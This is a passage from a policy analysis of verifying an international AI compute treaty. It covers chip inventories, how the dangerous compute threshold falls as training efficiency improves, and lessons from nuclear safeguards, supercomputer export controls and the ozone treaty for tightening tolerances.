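- programs that protect and encourage whistleblowers
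- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so the others would still work if one failed. They think violators could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of engineering problems, and existing chips without adequate security might need replacing. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

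Most of the technical layers monitor chips whose location inspectors already know. They would make it hard to misuse a declared data center, which matters because declared data centers contain most of the world's compute. For chips that never entered the inventory, inspectors would depend mainly on people and intelligence.

Several weak detection methods can be fairly strong in combination. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 25 percent chance of exposing a hidden cluster (Epoch AI's median for smuggling) and worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 58 percent. That might deter a company whose managers could go to prison, but a government might accept the risk if it believed a model trained on the cluster would decide a military rivalry.

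These chances would probably fall along with the significant quantity. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that small facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Baker and colleagues analyze only activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so their conclusions no longer apply to the smallest violation once the significant quantity has fallen to 1,000.

### How long an inventory can protect a treaty

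Some people expect chip accounting to work for a limited period, others think it can last only if governments also restrict research, and others want different kinds of verification to take over. The evidence best supports the second view, provided that the first count is accurate. Research restrictions can't make up for an inaccurate first count, because if it missed 100,000 H100-equivalents, a violator who controlled them could carry out the example run at once, whatever happened to *g* afterwards.

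If the first count is good, how long an inventory can protect a treaty depends mainly on *g*. If research continued freely, inspectors would have a year or two before the significant quantity fell below what satellites can find and the number of sample checks became unmanageable. At a *g* of 2, they would have several years, enough for a temporary pause but not for a halt meant to last decades. At 1.2, the inspectors' work would grow slowly, and hidden chips might wear out about as fast as the significant quantity fell. This is the only case in which an inventory could plausibly protect a treaty for more than a decade.

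Other kinds of verification can extend these periods, but they can't fully replace the inventory. Without a count, inspectors wouldn't know whether they were looking for 100 missing chips or 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise conclude that success depends on finding hidden facilities. But they don't recommend putting all research effort into finding them, because progress on monitoring known chips and tracking new ones may be easier.

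An inventory of AI chips stops being useful when a violator no longer needs AI chips, which would happen well before one home computer was enough. At MIRI's ratio of 3 to 10 consumer machines per H100, 100 H100-equivalents equal 300 to 1,000 home computers, which a small company could buy without attracting attention. In the running example, the significant quantity falls to 100 H100-equivalents after about two years if *g* is 10, seven years if *g* is 2, and 28 years if *g* is 1.2.

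Those dates may be too early, because home computers have less memory than AI chips and much slower connections between them. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training methods that need less communication would allow a run to spread across consumer hardware. They leave such hardware out of their analysis, so their finding that tracking new chips still works as the threshold falls holds only while a violator needs specialized chips.

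Inspectors could, in principle, extend the inventory to home computers. A strong objection is that few people would accept officials tracking the machines in their homes. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. One of their safeguards is to apply it only to large-scale computing, and counting home computers would remove that safeguard. Limiting the sale of faster consumer chips would be less intrusive, and the draft by Scher and colleagues already provides for export controls on some chips not designed for AI. However, such limits would not affect the computers that people already own.

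## Whether tolerances should tighten on a schedule

A tolerance that is safe when a treaty takes effect becomes unsafe once the significant quantity falls below it. Negotiators can set a very low tolerance at the start, lower it over the years, or combine the two. Governments have faced similar choices before. Nuclear inspectors have kept their significant quantities fixed for decades, the United States repeatedly raised its export thresholds for powerful computers, and the parties to the ozone treaty tightened their limits faster than they had first agreed.

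### Why the nuclear values never moved

The IAEA's significant quantities began as provisional figures. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) reports that the agency's technical advisers proposed them in 1977 as guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

The best-known criticism of the significant quantities for nuclear material came from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, argued for an eightfold cut, from 8 kg to 1 kg for plutonium and from 25 kg to 3 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. They based their case on designs from the 1940s and early 1950s. The Nagasaki bomb used 6.1 kg of plutonium and exploded with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. They estimated that the same design with 3 kg would still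 produce 1,000 tons, and that a skilled designer could get that from 1 kg. The United States had tested devices with 1 to 2 kg as early as 1951. By the 1990s, so much design information was public that they thought inspectors should assume a skilled adversary.

They also wanted the threshold well below the amount needed for one bomb, because a country can take material from several plants. The same reasoning applies to chips. If 20 countries could each lose 800 H100-equivalents without consequences, a smuggling network could in principle collect all 16,000 that the running example requires.

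The IAEA replied in September 1994 that it had reviewed the values repeatedly but, after weighing the physics, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, had never found enough reason to change them. A spokesman told *The Wall Street Journal*, in an article that Cochran and Paine reprint, that the agency had known for some time that the values were too high, but that its member states set them. Lower values could easily double the $68 million a year that the agency spent on inspections.

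Other experts disagreed about how far to lower the standard. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the US government, wanted the plutonium value cut to 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake", because it wasn't clear that terrorists could do what skilled designers could. An official at a nuclear fuel company said plants would need expensive new instruments throughout, and suspected that the real aim was to shut down plutonium reprocessing.

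Most of these replies concern what inspectors can afford, not how much plutonium a bomb needs. The IAEA uses one number both as its estimate of what a bomb needs and as its inspection standard, so the cost of inspections has helped keep that estimate high. A chip treaty could avoid this by publishing both the estimated significant quantity and the tolerance that inspectors enforce, so that everybody could see if the tolerance were too loose.

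The values in the nuclear dispute differ by about a factor of eight. If *g* is 3, a fixed value for AI compute would be wrong by that much in less than two years.

### Why computer thresholds rose a thousandfold

The United States long restricted exports of powerful computers because foreign governments could use them to design weapons or break codes. Exporters needed a license for any machine above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

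*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) sets out a method for choosing that speed by finding a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the speed of the best computers whose spread can't be stopped, because so many companies make and resell them. A threshold below it would be ineffectual, damage the credibility of the controls and burden American industry. The upper bound is the lowest speed that an important military use requires. A threshold above it would let buyers get machines good enough for that use. If the lower bound rises past the upper one, no threshold can prevent the use.

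In mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found a group of military research uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of operational uses at about 10,000. They expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, which would put some of the research uses beyond control. Better algorithms were also reducing the computing power a given problem required, an effect that *g* measures for AI. They recommended updating both bounds at least once a year and complained that the government tended to put off reviews until industry pressure built up.

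The export control threshold for high-performance computers rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994 (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). By 2002, exporters could ship machines of up to 190,000 MTOPS to countries such as China, India and Russia without an individual license. The threshold had increased nearly a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1992.

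The threshold therefore rose while the computing power needed for a given weapons problem fell. Officials followed the lower bound because they could not control machines that anyone could buy. A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University, found that the controls were still viable but much weaker than before. It had become hard to name a use that was extremely important, that a hostile country would pursue effectively, and that controls could still prevent.

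An AI treaty would have the same two bounds. The lower is the smallest hidden cluster that inspectors can find, and the upper is the significant quantity. If inspectors relied on satellites alone and could detect clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the running example would begin with a usable range of 10,000 to 16,000. That range would disappear after about five months at a *g* of 3, and after about two and a half years at 1.2.

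The export controls also show that regular reviews can delay changes. From 1997, the president had to justify each increase to Congress in writing and then wait six months. This wait kept the changes announced in August 2000 from taking full effect until the next fiscal year, according to the *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002). The delay annoyed exporters, but it would be dangerous in a treaty whose limits have to come down, because the significant quantity would keep falling during the wait.

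The written justifications did not guarantee a careful review either. The audit agency of the US Congress, GAO (2002), found that the report for the increase to 190,000 MTOPS focused on how widely available such computers were and did not fully meet the legal requirements. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) examined the next change, which also replaced MTOPS with a new measure. The auditors could not determine why officials had chosen the new threshold over the alternatives. Of the 29 computers the government had licensed for export under extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need a license. The Defense Department replied that computing changed too fast for anyone to analyze every military use.

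Reviews of an AI tolerance could drift in the same way. Inspectors can easily show that they cannot enforce a given tolerance, but the danger of raising it is hard to quantify. If they only have to show that they cannot enforce it, the tolerance will be set by what they can enforce rather than by the significant quantity.

### How the ozone treaty tightened its limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more encouraging precedent. It first required industrialized countries to halve their production and use of the main ozone-damaging chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrialized countries forward to 1996.

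A procedure in Article 2 of the treaty made this possible. Expert panels assess the science and the available technology at least every four years. The parties can then adjust the limits for any substance the treaty already covers. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the industrialized countries voting. The new limit binds every party six months after formal notice, without ratification, which is required only for larger changes such as adding a new substance.

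The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no comparable shortcut. An amendment needs approval from a majority of all members, including every recognized nuclear-weapon state and every member on the IAEA's board. If negotiators wrote a chip tolerance into a treaty with rules like these, they would probably never change it in time.

Tightening tolerances would be harder under a chip treaty than it was under the ozone treaty. Companies developed substitutes for CFCs, which made further cuts easier to accept, but a lower chip tolerance requires a country to find chips it has already lost. Suppose a country is missing 700 H100-equivalents when its tolerance falls from 760 to 250. It has lost no more chips since the last inspection, but it now has to account for 450 of the missing ones or come under suspicion.

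### What drafts and current law allow

Scher and colleagues would let governments change their training limits during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect. They want only a small number of parties to have to approve a change, so that the agreement can respond quickly.

MIRI justifies starting so low by comparing the uncertainty about dangerous models to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance. It accepts that a limit set too low would sacrifice much of AI's value. Its explanation contains no timetable for lowering the limits afterward. The agreement relies on a low starting point, a ban on research and the option to revise.

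The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra safety duties for its developer. The European Commission can change this threshold to keep up with technology, and the act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months, a period either can extend to six. The Commission can also apply the extra duties to a model trained with less compute if it judges the model equally capable, so it can respond to an unexpectedly capable model without changing the threshold.

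The EU threshold, however, is meant to identify the most advanced models of the day, so the Commission might well raise it as ordinary models grow. A treaty against one fixed capability needs a limit that falls. Negotiators could still borrow the EU's procedure, in which a change takes effect unless someone blocks it.

### How low a tolerance has to start

Whichever way governments revise a tolerance, it has to remain safe until the next revision takes effect. If Q is the estimated significant quantity, d is the time until then in years, and J is the largest sudden gain that negotiators want to allow for, the tolerance T should be no higher than

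T = Q / (g^d × J)

Suppose that *g* is 3, a new tolerance takes effect every year, and negotiators allow for one innovation that divides compute needs by 7, about the low estimate for the Transformer. Over the year, the ordinary trend divides the significant quantity by 3 and the innovation divides it by another 7, so the tolerance must start at 1/21 of the estimate. In the running example, the estimate is 16,000 H100-equivalents, so the tolerance must start at about 760, or one in 26,000 of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

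The table shows how the number changes with the time between revisions, using the same sevenfold allowance. Four years is the longest interval between expert assessments under the Montreal Protocol.

| *g* | New tolerance every year | Every two years | Every four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1,900 | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 1,140 | 570 | 140 |
| 3 | 760 | 250 | 28 |
| 10 | 230 | 23 | less than 1 |

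Under a successful ban, the interval hardly matters. If research continues freely, a four-year cycle like that of the ozone treaty would be useless.

Any delay in putting a new tolerance into effect lengthens the interval. If governments take six months to do so after a yearly review, the divisor at a *g* of 3 rises from 21 to 36, and the tolerance falls from 760 to 440. The formula also assumes the estimate of Q is correct. To allow for a tenfold error in Q, negotiators would have to divide by another 10, which would reduce the tolerance of 760 to 76.

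The allowance for a sudden gain also works only once. If the sevenfold innovation arrives, the significant quantity at the end of the year is 760. To restore the same margin, the parties would have to cut the tolerance from 760 to 36 in one step, rather than to about 250 without the innovation. The largest reduction would therefore come when a violation had become much easier, and a party with poor records would have the strongest reason to refuse it.

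### Four ways to set the number

Negotiators could fix a low tolerance for the treaty's whole life, agree in advance on a yearly reduction, tie the tolerance to measured efficiency, or let a technical body revise it periodically. The table's ratings are judgments based on the precedents and the calculations above.

| Design | Predictability | Room for manipulation | Response to a sudden innovation | Cost to legitimate users | Chance that parties refuse the next step |
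|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and low | Very high | Very little after signing | None beyond the starting margin | High from the first day | None, since there is no next step |
| Yearly reduction | High | Little after signing | None beyond the starting margin | Rises each year, even if progress stops | Moderate, and rising as the number gets small |
| Tied to measured efficiency | Low | High | Fast if the method is public | Rises only as fast as the measured danger | Moderate, through disputes over the data |
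| Periodic revision | Medium | Moderate | Fast if the body can act between reviews | Depends on its decisions | High if every cut needs consent |

A fixed tolerance must still be low enough on the treaty's last day. In the running example, with the sevenfold allowance and a *g* of 1.2, it would have to be set at about 370 chips to last ten years, or about 60 to last 20. At a *g* of 2, a ten-year tolerance would be two chips, so a fixed tolerance is practical only with an effective research ban. It also requires the greatest accuracy at the start, when the records are worst.

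MIRI's limit on training runs follows this approach. At 10^24 FLOP, it is 500 times below the 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the running example. Nobody knows the dangerous amount, but if it were the larger figure, the limit would stay below it for about 34 years at a *g* of 1.2 and less than six years at a *g* of 3. A single innovation that cut the compute needed sevenfold would shorten these periods to about 23 years and four years.

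A yearly reduction works only if its rate is about right. If the parties halve the tolerance every year but *g* is 3, the sevenfold margin disappears in less than five years. If they divide it by 3 every year and a ban holds *g* at 1.2, after five years the tolerance is nearly 100 times tighter than it needs to be. The schedule would also need a stopping point, because a tolerance of 760 chips that falls threefold a year drops below one chip after about six years. The main advantage of a schedule is that governments accept the cuts before they know whose records will fall short, and the tolerance then falls without further action.

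Tying the tolerance to measured efficiency would avoid guessing the rate in advance. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which does not represent the main panel's views, called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and favored indexing performance levels. But the speed of a computer is much easier to measure than the efficiency of training methods. If *g* could be anywhere from 3 to 60, the tolerance for the coming year in the running example could be anywhere from 760 down to 38. Governments would have a stake in which models the analysts counted, and a government that wanted a loose tolerance could keep its most efficient methods secret.

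Even the simpler measurement was disputed under the computer controls. GAO criticized officials for relying on a public ranking of supercomputers based on results reported by the machines' owners. The Commerce Department replied that the ranking was reliable and that Defense Department tests on comparable machines had given consistent results, but GAO could not confirm how many machines officials had checked.

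Periodic revision is the most flexible design and the easiest to block. A technical body could consider secret intelligence, weigh conflicting estimates and respond within days to a new method. But if the United States and China both had to approve every cut, either could keep the tolerance high by doing nothing. In 1993, a partner's objection limited a loosening of export controls when the United States wanted to raise a joint threshold to 2,000 MTOPS and Japan agreed only to 1,500.

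Combining these designs would work better than using any one alone. The tolerance could fall automatically each year at an agreed rate, and the technical body could order an extra cut after a sudden innovation. Governments could skip or reverse a cut only by a vote, so a deadlock would leave the tighter tolerance in force. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the technical body's director a temporary emergency power over the definition of restricted research, and negotiators could extend that power to the tolerance.

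However, automatic cuts to the tolerance could push a country into apparent violation because of old clerical errors. A country that expected this might leave the treaty. Countries should therefore have time to investigate a discrepancy before they face penalties, although a violator would use that time to train.

### Setting a rate that nobody can see

A research ban would remove most of the published models that a tolerance tied to measured efficiency would depend on.

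A ban would make some forecasts easier. MIRI points out that scaling laws predict results well only when algorithms and data stay the same. If a ban did freeze both, researchers could predict more confidently what a training run of a given size would produce. That would help governments choose a training limit for approved methods, but they still wouldn't know how efficient a secret laboratory had become.

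The remaining evidence could show that progress had been fast, but hardly ever that it had been slow. Suppose a capability took C₀ operations when the ban began, and *t* years later inspectors seize a model that reached it with C operations. Then the average rate was at least

g = (C₀ / C)^(1/t)

If the original model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the seized one took 10^25 three years later, *g* was at least 3.7, since another laboratory might have done better. If inspectors find no such model, either nobody has made progress or the inspectors have missed it. An index based on discoveries would therefore understate *g* whenever detection was poor.

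The technical body could try to measure progress itself by employing a small team to look in secret for more efficient methods. The team's results would be a rough guide to what a covert group of the same size could achieve. But the team would be creating the knowledge that the ban is meant to prevent, and a leak could suddenly cut the significant quantity. Finding nothing would also prove little, since others might have better ideas.

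Under a ban, negotiators would have to choose a rate by judgment and write it into the treaty. They could cut the tolerance faster if a seized model, an informant or a publication from outside the treaty showed that *g* was higher than assumed. They should be slow to relax it if their only reason is that they have seen no progress.

### The case against tightening

One objection is that inspectors cannot enforce a tolerance smaller than what they can detect. Inspectors making 3,700 random checks would almost certainly detect the removal of 16,000 declared chips, but would have only a 13 percent chance of detecting the removal of 760. The problem is worse for undeclared chips. If about a million remained unaccounted for after the first count, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect, that would be about 1,300 times a worldwide tolerance of 760. The tolerance would be exceeded constantly from the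 first day, so inspectors could not use a breach to identify who was cheating.

Cochran and Paine describe the same difficulty at a plutonium plant. About 15 kg of plutonium a year gets stuck in the equipment, and the operator can measure that amount to within 10 percent, so the uncertainty grows to nearly 8 kg, the current significant quantity, after about five years. If the significant quantity were 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed it in the first year, and inspectors would have to ask the operator to stop the plant and clean it out. Cochran and Paine consider this a reason to lower the value, because a diversion could otherwise stay hidden for years, though the plant's operator would see it as a reason not to.

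This objection is right about enforcement, but raising the tolerance doesn't make the missing chips less dangerous. In its 1994 reply to Cochran and Paine, the IAEA wrote that its chance of detecting a diversion varies continuously with the amount, so inspectors have some chance of catching even a small one. On that reasoning, governments could start with a tolerance that inspectors can enforce, even if it is above the significant quantity, and lower it as they trace more chips. Until the tolerance fell to the significant quantity, they would have to admit that the inventory alone could not prevent a violation and rely more on informants and intelligence.

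Another objection is that a successful ban makes reductions unnecessary. At a *g* of 1.2, a fixed tolerance of 370 would last ten years even with a sevenfold surprise, and yearly cuts would only give the parties more to argue about. But negotiators can't be sure that the ban will work. If *g* were 2, the significant quantity would fall to 370 after a little more than five years, or less than three if the surprise came as well. A small automatic cut would insure against that error. At 20 percent a year, it would take the tolerance from 1,900 to about 200 in ten years, which is within the range that a successful ban would require anyway.

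The objection most relevant to ordinary users is that the 16-chip limit on unmonitored groups, in the draft by Scher and colleagues, is already too strict. Sixteen H100s fill only two standard servers, which a small company or university group might easily own. Because the limit counts H100-equivalents, it allows fewer chips as they get faster. MIRI concedes that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably. It says easier monitoring would be a reason to choose higher limits, but it gave that consideration little weight. By the reasoning of Goodman and colleagues, a limit that governments can't enforce would discredit the other controls.

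The 16-chip limit governs where owners may keep chips, but it can conflict with the tolerance for missing chips. If owners did not have to register their small groups, 48 groups of 16 would use up a tolerance of 760. Governments could solve this by requiring owners to register every group, even if governments did not monitor how the chips were used. Registered chips would not count as missing, so inspectors could tighten the tolerance without taking hardware away. This would work until a single group of 16 was enough for the dangerous training run.
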